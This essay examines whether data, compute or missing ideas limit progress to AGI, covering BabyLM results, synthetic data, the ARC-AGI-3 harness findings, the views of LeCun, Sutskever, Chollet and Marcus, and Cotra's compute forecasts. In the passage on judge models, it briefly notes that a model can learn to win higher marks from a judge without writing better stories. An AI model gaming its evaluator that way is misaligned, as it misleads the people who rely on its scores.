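GPT-BERT scored higher with 10 million words than GPT-2 did with 100 million. On these tests, the better design and training exercise helped more than giving GPT-2 ten times as much text. The comparison somewhat overstates GPT-BERT's advantage, because the organisers describe their GPT-2 as a naive baseline. Progress since then has been slower. The best new entry of 2025 gained one point with 10 million words, by hiding the words that were hardest for the model to predict, and no new entry came near GPT-BERT with 100 million.

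Compute seems to have mattered less than design. Among the text-only entries, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between compute and score. But their rules had narrowed the range of compute. Teams that made more passes through the text had done better in 2024, so the organisers allowed only ten passes in 2025. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that the standard limits on words and passes still let entrants use more compute, for instance with a larger network.

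Some models trained on 100 million words match a 70-billion-parameter Llama at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They remain well below people on tests of understanding, and well below children at noticing when a speaker is being unhelpful or irrelevant. They also don't reliably pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the parts of a network responsible for this ability develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least twenty times the number of words a child gets. So models can learn grammar from surprisingly little text, and they trail children mostly in other abilities.

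Adding pictures has not closed the gap so far. The only 2025 entry that learned from both text and images scored 49.0 on the language tasks, below the 55.8 of the organisers' picture-trained baseline. The organisers suspect that the preprocessed images they supplied held the entry back, so its low score is weak evidence against LeCun's argument.

Larger models can also help small ones, which makes the results harder to interpret. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) used a large language model to summarise the contest's English text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. Combined with a larger network that reads single characters, this raised the score by 11 points over the baseline. Although the small model was trained on only about as many words as a child encounters, the model that rewrote its text had learned from far more.

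### Fixed text and unlimited compute

Kim and colleagues studied how much a model could improve with more compute but no more text. Using 200 million tokens of web text, about 160 million words, they looked for the lowest loss they could reach with no limit on compute.

Kim and colleagues tried the obvious methods, repeating the text more often and making the network larger. Taken too far, either one caused overfitting, in which the network began to memorise the passages and got worse at predicting new ones. The usual remedy is weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero during training, so a weight stays large only if training on the text repeatedly reinforces it. Their largest networks needed about 30 times the standard amount of weight decay. With that change, larger networks always did better.

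They then trained several networks on the same text, from different random starts, and averaged their predictions. Each network seems to learn somewhat different regularities, so the average is more accurate than any single network's predictions. A group of three 300-million-parameter networks did better than the estimated limit for a single network of any size.

| Method | Estimated best loss | Text saved, at the estimated limit | Text saved, best model trained |
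|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, with repetition | 3.75 | – | – |
| More weight decay, larger networks | 3.43 | 2.29-fold | 2.09-fold |
| The same, with many networks averaged | 3.17 | 5.17-fold | 3.75-fold |

In the Chinchilla formula, needing 5.17 times less text is like dividing the constant B by about 1.8. These methods are not very deep, since weight decay and averaging are both decades old, but someone still had to work out how to use them when text is scarce and compute isn't.

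They also take a lot of computing power to train. The best model consisted of five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each. If each made 16 passes through the text, as the study's rule of thumb implies, training them took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 11,000 times the amount prescribed by the Chinchilla rule for 200 million tokens. The computing power needed to run the models is easier to reduce. A single small network trained on the output of eight others kept 83% of their advantage.

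Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that the saving stayed about the same. If it also held for the whole stock of public text, 300 trillion tokens would be as useful for training as about 1,550 trillion are now. With demand doubling every year, the text would run out less than two and a half years later than it otherwise would. A fivefold saving is small compared with the 110,000-fold gap between Llama 3 and a child.

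Kim and colleagues' most striking figure comes from mathematics. They gave an existing model further training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Eight such models together averaged 40.6%, while one model trained on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. But the model trained on the full set used the original settings, and better settings alone raised the score of a single model trained on the smaller set from 30.6% to 35.8%. With well-tuned settings, a model trained on all 73 billion tokens would probably have beaten the eight models.

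### How compute becomes data

A program can check whether a number solves an equation, whether a proof follows from its premises, or whether code passes its tests. Developers use these checkers to create training data. The model writes many attempts at a problem, the checker marks them, and reinforcement learning makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Developers can also add the correct solutions to the training text.

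The compute needed to generate correct solutions depends on how often the model succeeds. Writing one token takes about 2 × N FLOP for a model with N parameters, a third of what training on one takes. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a 1,000-token attempt takes 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP. The next table shows the compute needed for a trillion tokens of correct solutions, not including checking.

| Success rate | Attempts per correct solution | FLOP for a trillion correct tokens | For comparison |
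|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.8 × 10^23 | Half of Gopher's training |
| 1% | 100 | 1.4 × 10^25 | Most of GPT-4's |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10^27 | Nearly three times Grok 4's |

If the model never succeeds at a problem, more compute won't produce correct solutions. The method therefore works best on problems just beyond what the model can already do. As the model improves, problems that once required too much compute become practical. Developers also need a supply of varied problems, since a billion solutions to the same exercise would teach the model very little.

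Training models on their own output has worked very well in mathematics and programming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes reasoning models that learned from millions of chains of steps they had produced. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematical problems, the best score rose from under 2% in 2024 to about 25% with GPT-5 in 2025, and later models have scored much higher. The stock of web text hardly grew in that time, so more text can't explain the rise.

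The same report lists creative writing, strategic planning and scientific hypotheses as areas where answers are hard or impossible to check. A model trained on its own unchecked output in these areas can suffer model collapse, in which each generation inherits the errors of the last and adds more. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) adds that synthetic text is less varied than human writing. But collapse isn't inevitable. Kim and colleagues trained a fresh network on a mixture of real text and text from another network of the same design, and the new network did clearly better than the one that generated the text. The generated text wasn't checked, but the new network got more out of the same 200 million tokens and learned no new facts.

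Another model acting as a judge might substitute for a checker. In a small example from BabyLM's 2025 track for learning by interaction, the winning model wrote endings to stories, and a larger Llama model marked them for coherence, readability and creativity. The winner scored 54.4 on the language tasks, slightly below the naive GPT-2 that had only read 100 million words. Those tasks don't measure storytelling, so the winner may have learned something from the judge that the score doesn't reflect. But a judge model can consistently overlook some flaws, and a model can learn to get higher marks from it without writing better stories.

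### A third limit or a symptom?

Gopher had too little training data in 2021 because its developers misjudged how to divide compute between model size and training data. Text was not scarce, since Gopher had used only about a thousandth of what Epoch AI now counts as usable.

The coming shortage is more real, because developers who want to keep doubling their training text will eventually run out. But the shortage applies to a particular way of learning. Children show that 100 million words are enough for a learner with the right design and some experience of the world. Developers can collect such experience with cameras and robots, but they would need to know how to use it. For problems whose answers can be checked reliably, they can already use computing power to generate new training data.

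Some data can't come from either source. No system, however efficiently it learns, can work out whether a new drug is safe for the liver or whether customers will like a product if nothing in its training bears on the answer. Someone has to test the drug or product and wait for the results, and a faster computer doesn't shorten a one-year trial. For questions like these, data is a third limit, separate from understanding and computing power. But people face the same limit, so a system can match them without escaping it. The shortage of data is therefore an obstacle to AGI mostly because present systems learn inefficiently. So far, compute has made up for that inefficiency best on tasks where a program can check the answers.

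## Do today's systems lack something that scaling cannot supply?

A large language model is trained on about a hundred thousand times as many words as a child needs to learn to talk. Some researchers conclude that these models lack an idea that scaling (training larger models on more data with more compute) will not supply. They disagree about what the idea is. Besides Yann LeCun's, the best-known positions are those of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI); François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests of reasoning; the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus; and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind. Each position implies a prediction that a test could refute.

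| Who | What is missing | A result that would count against him |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | A model of the world, learned from sensory data | A scaled-up language model learns a new physical job as quickly as a person |
| Sutskever | The ability to generalise well | A model trained by present methods does well at work unlike its training, after little practice |
| Chollet | An efficient way to acquire new skills | A model masters unfamiliar tasks with no more experience than people need |
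| Marcus | Reliable reasoning with symbols | A network with no symbolic parts applies a rule correctly far outside its training examples |
| Hassabis | Perhaps one or two breakthroughs, such as continual learning | Larger versions of present systems learn lasting skills on the job |

### Predicting the gist of a scene

LeCun left Meta in 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build world models, which predict what will happen next and what would happen if the system acted. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he still considers language models a dead end. Part of his argument is that a language model can give every possible next token a probability because it chooses from a fixed list, but video has no such list. Much of what happens in video is also unpredictable and unimportant, like the flicker of leaves behind a moving car.

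Suppose a pixel is equally likely to turn black (0) or white (1), and training penalises the square of the error. Guessing black or white gives an average penalty of 0.5, while guessing grey (0.5) gives 0.25, so the system learns to predict grey. Over a whole picture, this produces a blur. Newer video generators avoid the blur by picking one of the possible outcomes, but they still have to draw details such as leaves.

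LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which works like this:

1. A neural network called an encoder turns what the system has seen so far into an embedding, a list of numbers much shorter than the list of pixels.
2. A second encoder, often a slowly updated copy of the first, does the same for what comes next.
3. A third network, the predictor, takes the first embedding and tries to predict the second. In versions for robots it also takes a proposed action.
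4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the predicted embedding and the real one.

The system never has to redraw the picture, so the encoder can make prediction easier by ignoring the leaves. But an encoder that ignored everything, giving the same numbers for every picture, would allow perfect predictions and be useless. Designers call this collapse and prevent it in various ways, such as penalising embeddings that are too alike for different pictures.

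A robot can use the predictor to plan. It encodes a picture of the goal, predicts the embedding each possible action would lead to, and chooses the action whose predicted embedding is closest to the goal's. If the goal's embedding is (3, 1), and the predicted embeddings are (2, 1) for a push and (0, 2) for a lift, the robot pushes. Transformer reports that a robot using V-JEPA 2, a model of this type from Meta, moved particular objects on command without having seen them before.

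Pascale Fung of AMI Labs claimed at a conference in July 2026 that JEPA has a structural advantage over world models that generate pictures, according to Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁*. That seems right for unimportant details such as leaves, but JEPA has an averaging problem too. If a ball might roll left or right, the predictor tends towards an embedding somewhere between the two, even though the ball's direction matters.

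LeCun has worked on a remedy with Randall Balestriero and Kerda Varaku, which Head Topics' *Counterfactual World Models Enable Zero-Shot Physics Inference for Robots* explains with a boat crossing a river. The model predicts where the boat will end up if it steers left, but a hidden current carries it two metres further downstream. To work out where the boat would have gone if it had steered right, the system adds the same two metres to its prediction for steering right. This works over short steps because the effects of steering and of the current both grow in proportion to the time t, while any interaction between them grows with t². A step a tenth as long makes the two effects ten times smaller and the interaction a hundred times smaller. A long plan is harder because the robot can observe the result of its first step but has to predict the rest.

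### The student who practised for 10,000 hours

In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from late 2025, Patel asked Sutskever why models did so well on tests but had so much less effect on the economy. Sutskever compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. They agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, because developers gather every competition problem they can find, generate variations, and train models on all of them. He also suspects that developers choose exercises for reinforcement learning with the published tests in mind. If models trained this way generalise poorly, they will do better on tests than at work.

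Patel asked why models need so much more data than people. Sutskever suggested that evolution might explain the difference in vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them, so he infers that people have a better general method of learning. This is consistent with the size of the genome, which is large enough to encode a learning method but too small to encode a trained network. However, the argument is weaker than it looks because programming may draw on much older abilities, such as language and planning.

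Sutskever suggests that people learn partly by using a value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the result is known. In basic reinforcement learning, a model may take 100,000 steps before it gets a score, and it learns nothing until then. With a good value function, it could recognise after 1,000 steps that an approach was failing, learn from that, and save the other 99% of the computation. Similarly, a chess player who loses a piece doesn't have to finish the game to know that something went wrong. Sutskever thinks emotions may act as a value function in people. He recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage and still did well on puzzles and tests, but took hours to choose his socks.

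However, Sutskever doesn't think the value function is the missing idea. He said that developers can do anything without one that they can do with one, only more slowly, so compute can replace it. He has a deeper principle in mind but would not discuss it, so nobody else can check whether compute could replace that too. He also said that matching human learning could be harder than he expects if neurons do more computation than people think. In that case, computing power would be part of the limit.

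He thinks a hundred times more scale would make a difference but would not transform everything, which is a more moderate view than the phrase "dead end" suggests. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and thinks research has now become the priority again, "just with big computers".

### Copying an odd number

Marcus led the study mentioned earlier in which seven-month-old babies recognised an ABA pattern in new syllables. In a 2001 book he described a similar test for machines. A simple network is trained to copy binary numbers, but only even ones, so the last digit is always 0. Given the odd number 1111, it outputs 1110. A person who understands that the output equals the input would copy the final 1, but the network learned each digit separately and was never trained to output a 1 in the last place. Marcus proposes a hybrid that combines neural networks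 with explicit symbols, so that a rule such as "output = x" holds for any x.

Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, tested how well symbolic methods could perform without any neural network. Their program, AlexNot, looks for the short program that best accounts for a puzzle's examples. It repeatedly alters its candidates and keeps the better ones, using hand-written pattern detectors to guide the search. It solved 13.33% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, taking 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and costing $0.000035 per puzzle. When Case and Danger combined it with the best neural entry from the previous year's contest, the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest's own puzzles.

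The leading language models score far higher on ARC-AGI-2, at far greater cost. Marcus, like McCarthy, makes one claim about what is possible and another about efficiency. AlexNot supports his claim about efficiency but gives little support to the claim that networks cannot reason reliably without a symbolic component. Case and Danger don't advocate a return to purely symbolic programs.

### Games without instructions

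Chollet argues that a system can have many skills and still be bad at acquiring new ones. In *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, Afifi-Sabet recalls Chollet's remark that OpenAI had set progress towards AGI back by five to ten years because so much funding went to language models instead of other approaches. Like AlexNot, Chollet favours searching for programs that solve a problem, using a neural network to predict which ones are worth trying.

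François Chollet's tests measure how people and machines handle unfamiliar problems. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling every enclosed area with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, work out what counts as winning, and then win. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people.

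These are the best scores by leading models at the start and end of each record.

| Test | Date | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | About 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Above 90% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard conditions | March 2026 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard conditions | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, with the provider's context management | September 2026 | 99.9% |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved both September scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares it with about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. At its highest reasoning effort, and with the provider's context management, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded, had expected people to stay ahead of machines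 in this kind of efficiency.

In small worlds with fixed rules, the prediction that follows from Chollet's claim has failed. Astra's notes also count against simple versions of the other claims. Astra developed its own shorthand for each game to record details such as the turn number, the player's coordinates, and the order in which to operate a set of mechanisms. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added combat rules and a model of moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. So a language model can build a symbolic model of a world it has not seen before. These games don't test whether it can do so using data from cameras and hands, which is LeCun's question.

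ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games, which have deterministic rules and fixed goals, cover very few skills. The number of actions a model takes also doesn't account for how much it practised beforehand. Someone who has spent years on puzzle games will need fewer actions than a beginner, and outsiders don't know how many games Astra's training included.

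### The same model with a better memory

A harness is the program that connects a model to a test. It shows the model the screen, passes on its moves, and controls how much of the test's history it receives. ARC Prize's standard harness runs every company's model under the same conditions and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. The table shows Astra's results at four of the six settings for how much it reasons.

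| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. The adapter runs were also cheaper.

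OpenAI had found the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced only a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, so 100% is well above average human performance.

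| | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, record compacted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The comparison is imperfect because Sol's scores are for the public games and Astra's are for a set that ARC Prize keeps mostly hidden. If the scores are taken at face value, the harness adds 25 points for Sol and 36 for Astra, while the newer model adds 49 points with the standard harness and 60 with the other. The Shapley value, which averages over the two orders in which the model and harness could be changed, attributes about 55 of the 85 points to the model and about 30 to the harness.

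The design changes behind those 30 points required no extra training and reduced the compute needed to run the model. The knowledge behind them was no deeper than the Chinchilla rule, since OpenAI already used both settings in its own products. A low score can therefore reflect a poor setup around a model. Sol's 13.3% was partly the result of a faulty memory, so it was not proof of a missing principle.

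ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should nevertheless be able to solve the games under standard conditions. This is a reasonable demand, because the standard harness requires the model to select what to write down, as people also must. At maximum effort, Astra lost more than a third of its score when it had to rely on its own notes. But people can also remember what they were just thinking without writing it down, which the standard harness prevented Astra from doing.

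### Who gets the credit for Astra?

If the improvement from Sol to Astra came from a much larger training run, it would favour the view that compute is the limit. If it came from a new architecture, it would favour the view that understanding is. If it came from practice on thousands of similar games, it would support Sutskever's suspicion about how companies prepare for tests. Outsiders can't tell which it was. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research and major investments in pre-training (the initial training on text and other data), reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

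Google is no more forthcoming about how it trained its newest flagship, announced at the end of September 2026. Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* summarises the company's disclosure as the usual variety of data and typical methods, on Google's own chips. The release of newer models hasn't clarified the matter either. GPT-6.2 Astra and further versions of Gemini 4 had appeared on Arena by late November, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), but Arena ranks models by users' votes and doesn't test how quickly they learn.

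A controlled experiment could separate the effect of compute from the effect of design. OpenAI could train Sol's design with Astra's compute, or Astra's design with Sol's, and run both in the same harness. Companies probably make comparisons like this internally before they commit to a large run. Until one of them publishes the results, rapid progress is evidence that something in the mixture of compute, data and design works, and people on both sides can cite it as support.

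The gains make some sceptical claims much less plausible. Astra's success, whatever the reason for it, shows that a language model can adapt to an unfamiliar game. The gains are weaker evidence against Sutskever's claim because it concerns work outside the tests, where there are fewer good measurements.

### Learning on the job

Hassabis has said that AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs, and has named continual learning as a candidate.

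Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, takes a similar view. In May 2026 he said that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but that they still couldn't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs (The Decoder, *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*).

Developers normally freeze a model's weights after training, so it starts each conversation with the same weights, whereas a new employee gets better at a job over several months. Continuing to train the model on new tasks causes it to forget old ones. For example, a network with a single weight w might have an error of (w − 2)² on an old task and (w − 5)² on a new one. Training on the old task sets w to 2. Training on the new task then moves it to 5, and the error on the old task rises from 0 to 9. A real network has billions of weights,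 so some setting would probably suit both tasks, but training on the new task alone does not steer the weights toward it. Developers can prevent forgetting by mixing in examples of the old tasks, but training on them again takes more compute. So here too, compute can partly make up for the lack of a method, in this case one for learning new tasks without forgetting old ones.

Another approach is to leave the model's weights unchanged and let it keep written notes. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3 that uses the same Gemini model throughout and improves only by revising its memory. Each entry has a confidence level from 1, for an untested guess, to 5, for a rule the agent has confirmed repeatedly. The agent reviews its memory after every lost game and every completed level, so an early mistake is less likely to affect everything it does later.

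One model can also use notes written by another. Agno, a company that sells software for building agents, reports that a small Gemini model scored 37.33 on the public games by itself and 96.42 after it received notes from GPT-5.6, with a third as much output per game. The notes probably covered the same games, in which case the small model was following a walkthrough. It is also unclear how much a model can learn from notes. An employee's written instructions help a successor on the first day, but they don't replace years of practice, and some skills, such as riding a bicycle, can't be learned from instructions alone.

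### Robots and long tasks

LeCun's view has the most support in robotics. Vincent Mitchell of General Intuition, a start-up that trains models on video games, calls language models book smart but not street smart. In ETN's *Kielimallit eivät riitä roboteille* he says that robots still have difficulty handling objects, controlling movement and reacting to changes in their surroundings. He expects the near future to bring thousands of kinds of robot, each for a narrowly defined task, and no general-purpose machine.

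Mitchell mainly blames a shortage of data, because robots have nothing like the web's supply of text. General Intuition is trying to address that shortage with recordings of video games, which link what a player does to what happens next. Its world model MIRA, made with the research laboratory Kyutai, trained on 10,000 hours of the car-football game Rocket League. It simulates a four-player match in real time, at 20 frames a second, and responds to the players' key presses. A four-year-old has been awake for less than twice as long as that training footage, which covered only one game. The comparison is loose, since no child can produce video of a match, but it suggests that switching from text to video does not by itself make a system learn efficiently.

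Long tasks expose a different weakness. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will complete 100 steps without an error about 90% of the time, but 1,000 steps only 37% of the time. Success on long tasks therefore depends mostly on whether the model notices and repairs its errors. Sutskever described a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. Astra was tested more recently on games long enough that a model has to keep track of what it has learned. With the standard harness and little reasoning effort, its score fell to 17.5%, compared with 98.0% when the harness preserved its reasoning.

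### Are these only engineering problems?

OpenAI's experience with Sol is the best argument that existing methods can close the gaps in today's systems. The model seemed unable to learn from one move to the next, but changing two existing settings fixed much of the problem. Similarly, better notes might replace continual learning, large fleets of robots might collect the missing data, and a model that checks its own work might complete longer tasks. Transformer raises the possibility that language models will reach AGI, however people define it, before any of the alternatives is ready.

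If developers can solve a problem by combining known methods and paying for more compute, it doesn't require a new idea. Memory during a game now looks like such a problem. Learning a physical skill from a few attempts appears to require a new idea, because no combination of known methods seems to achieve it reliably. Generalisation is the hardest to judge, because developers can always train a model on the task it has just failed. This improves the product but doesn't show whether the model has become better at tasks left out of its training.

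Sceptics' claim becomes as hard to refute as McCarthy's if they decide after every success that it didn't require real intelligence. ARC Prize has avoided this so far by publishing its tests in advance, admitting that its guess about efficiency was wrong, and saying what the next test should cover, including open-ended innovation.

### Companies built on a missing idea

Several companies, of which LeCun's AMI Labs is the best known, are betting that present methods will fall short. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) reports on others, and on the computer scientist Louis Castricato, who began to feel in his eighth year of studying language models that he was hitting a dead end. One of these companies, General Intuition, has raised more than $650 million in a year.

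SSI had raised $3 billion by the time of Sutskever's interview. He argued that this is enough to test a new idea, since larger companies spend much of their money serving users and developing products. He noted that the original transformer experiments used no more than 64 chips from 2017, which he compared to about two of today's. Patel objected that OpenAI reportedly spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, and asked how SSI would recognise the next transformer among 50 ideas without comparable resources. Sutskever replied that other companies divide their compute among many projects. That answers part of the objection, but an idea that works only at large scale could still look like a failure at SSI.

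Outsiders have little to judge these companies by. A TechCrunch report of September 2026 was titled *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (ClawBeat, 2026), and SSI has not disclosed its central principle. The published work includes MIRA, the robot that used V-JEPA 2 (which came from Meta, before AMI Labs existed) and the boat method, which needed only a small predictor on top of existing encoders. These are useful results on limited tasks, but none shows a new design overtaking language models at general reasoning.

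Tufa Labs' entry, The Duck, won the ARC Prize's first milestone award for ARC-AGI-3 in 2026, and it still relies on a language model. It uses a small open model that turns each game into Python variables, writes code to analyse them, makes a move and checks the result (ARC Prize, 2026). This is close to the hybrid that Marcus recommends, except that the language model writes the symbolic part itself.

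## Can trends in computing power date human-level AI?

Nobody can predict from a trend when a missing idea will arrive, but computing power has grown steadily for decades. Forecasters have therefore tried to estimate how much computing power human-level AI needs and when that much will be available. One well-known forecast of this kind has proved wrong, and enough years have passed to check the assumptions behind another.

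### The hardware of 2010

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec forecast machines of human intelligence for about 2010. He expected supercomputers to reach 10^13 operations a second by then, his estimate for the brain. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* dates the first supercomputer that fast to 2008, and Moravec counted several by 2004. Although the hardware was available by 2010, no machine had reached human intelligence.

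The forecast did not account for training time. A computer that only matches the brain's speed takes as long as a brain does to perform a childhood's worth of computation. If someone had started the right program on such a machine in 2008, it would have taken until 2040 to finish the equivalent of 32 years of growing up.

### Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a much more elaborate forecast in 2020 that did include training. She asked when a developer could afford the compute for a "transformative model", one that, run in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is a definition by effect, so it isn't quite the same as AGI. From the summary by Epoch AI and an explainer by the blogger Scott Alexander, *Biological Anchors* (2022), the calculation goes like this:

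1. Estimate the FLOP needed to train the model with the methods of 2020.
2. Reduce that figure each year for algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that it would halve every two to three years.
3. Convert it to dollars. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, and Cotra assumed that the price would halve every two and a half years until computation was a million times cheaper.
4. Compare the cost with what a developer would pay. Cotra assumed $1 billion for a single training run in 2025, doubling every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

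The hardest step is the initial estimate, for which Cotra used six biological anchors.

| Anchor | Source of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from quick feedback | 10^32 | 15–20% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
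| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network with slower feedback | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network with very slow feedback | 10^37 | 15–20% |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Epoch AI gives the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%, while Alexander reverses the two figures. Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low.

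The three neural network anchors start from Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. Cotra raised this tenfold, partly because human designs are often less efficient than natural ones. She assumed about 10 FLOP per parameter for each second of experience, which gives a model with 10^15 parameters. She then used scaling laws to estimate the training compute at roughly 10^30 FLOP multiplied by the horizon in seconds. The horizon is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. A model can check a guess at the next word immediately, but it may take years to find out whether a business plan was good. The medium horizon runs from a thousand seconds to a million (about 12 days). Its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 10^4.5 seconds, and multiplying this by 10^30 gives the table's 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

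The 10^24 FLOP calculated earlier for the lifetime anchor is only about three times the compute used to train GPT-3. Cotra thought this far too low and settled on a median 10,000 times higher. Alexander's version of the evolution calculation multiplies 10^16 seconds by 10^20 animals alive at any time and by 10^5 FLOP/s per animal. The last figure is for a nematode worm, because worms are so numerous that larger animals hardly affect the total.

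The next table shows the remaining steps for a requirement of 10^33 FLOP, assuming that the compute needed and the price of compute both halve every two and a half years.

| Year | FLOP needed | FLOP per dollar | Cost of training | What a developer would spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10^33 | 10^17 | $10 quadrillion | – |
| 2030 | 6 × 10^31 | 1.6 × 10^18 | $39 trillion | $6 billion |
| 2040 | 4 × 10^30 | 2.6 × 10^19 | $150 billion | $180 billion |

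On these assumptions, a developer could afford the model in 2040. A requirement ten times larger would delay the date by about two and a half years, or about four years once spending reached its cap. Anchors that differ enormously in FLOP can therefore give fairly similar dates.

Cotra combined all the anchors and got a 10% chance that the compute would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She released the work as a draft. In the accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she called her estimates "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the main charts widely.

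### Yudkowsky's 20 watts

In 2021, Yudkowsky rejected forecasts that use trends in computing power to date human-level AI, because he believed the compute a mind needs depends on what its builders know. Forecasters can graph the growth of computing power, but not the growth of that knowledge. The brain shows how much compute evolution needed, but engineers don't work the way evolution does.

He compared computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. That forecast seems absurd because we know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that forecasts based on computation sound reasonable only because we know less about how brains and chips use it.

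Cotra's model does allow for better methods, but Yudkowsky replied that a smooth yearly improvement can't stand in for a new kind of method. By his reckoning, her rate of improvement implied that researchers could have matched GPT-2 without the transformer, or anything else invented after 2017, by using about twice as much compute. It also implied that they could have reached professional-level Go with the techniques of 2006 and 8 to 16 times the compute of DeepMind's AlphaGo. The later experiments with LSTMs support him on the first example, since they suggest that LSTMs would need hundreds of times as much compute to match transformers at that scale.

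He also argued that a forecast based on today's methods will probably give too late a date, because people rarely lose knowledge and so the compute they need to build a mind falls over time. He gave mixture of experts as an example of what might reduce the compute needed for training, but added that he didn't really expect it to lead anywhere. DeepSeek-V3 and other large models now depend on it. He was right that more efficient methods would appear, but his doubts about this one show how hard it is to predict which methods will succeed.

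Moravec's forecast was too *early*, which weakens the argument about direction. If the known methods can never produce a mind, a forecast that assumes they can will also be too early. Yudkowsky suspected that the GPT design had a limit like this, and expected it to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. That guess now looks wrong, though developers have also changed their training methods considerably since then.

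A less serious objection was Platt's law, a half-joking rule that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years ahead. Cotra's median was 32 years ahead, while Moravec's date and one that Kurzweil gave in 2001 were each 22 years ahead. The law reflects a suspicion that forecasters adjust their assumptions until the answer sounds respectable. Even if they do, that doesn't show which of Cotra's assumptions was wrong.

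### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, answered that Yudkowsky had attacked a claim that isn't part of the model. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), he quotes Cotra's argument that once a developer can afford one route to transformative AI, somebody will plausibly have taken that route or a cheaper one. On this reading, the brain figures give a soft upper bound on how long transformative AI will take, not a prediction of how anyone will build it.

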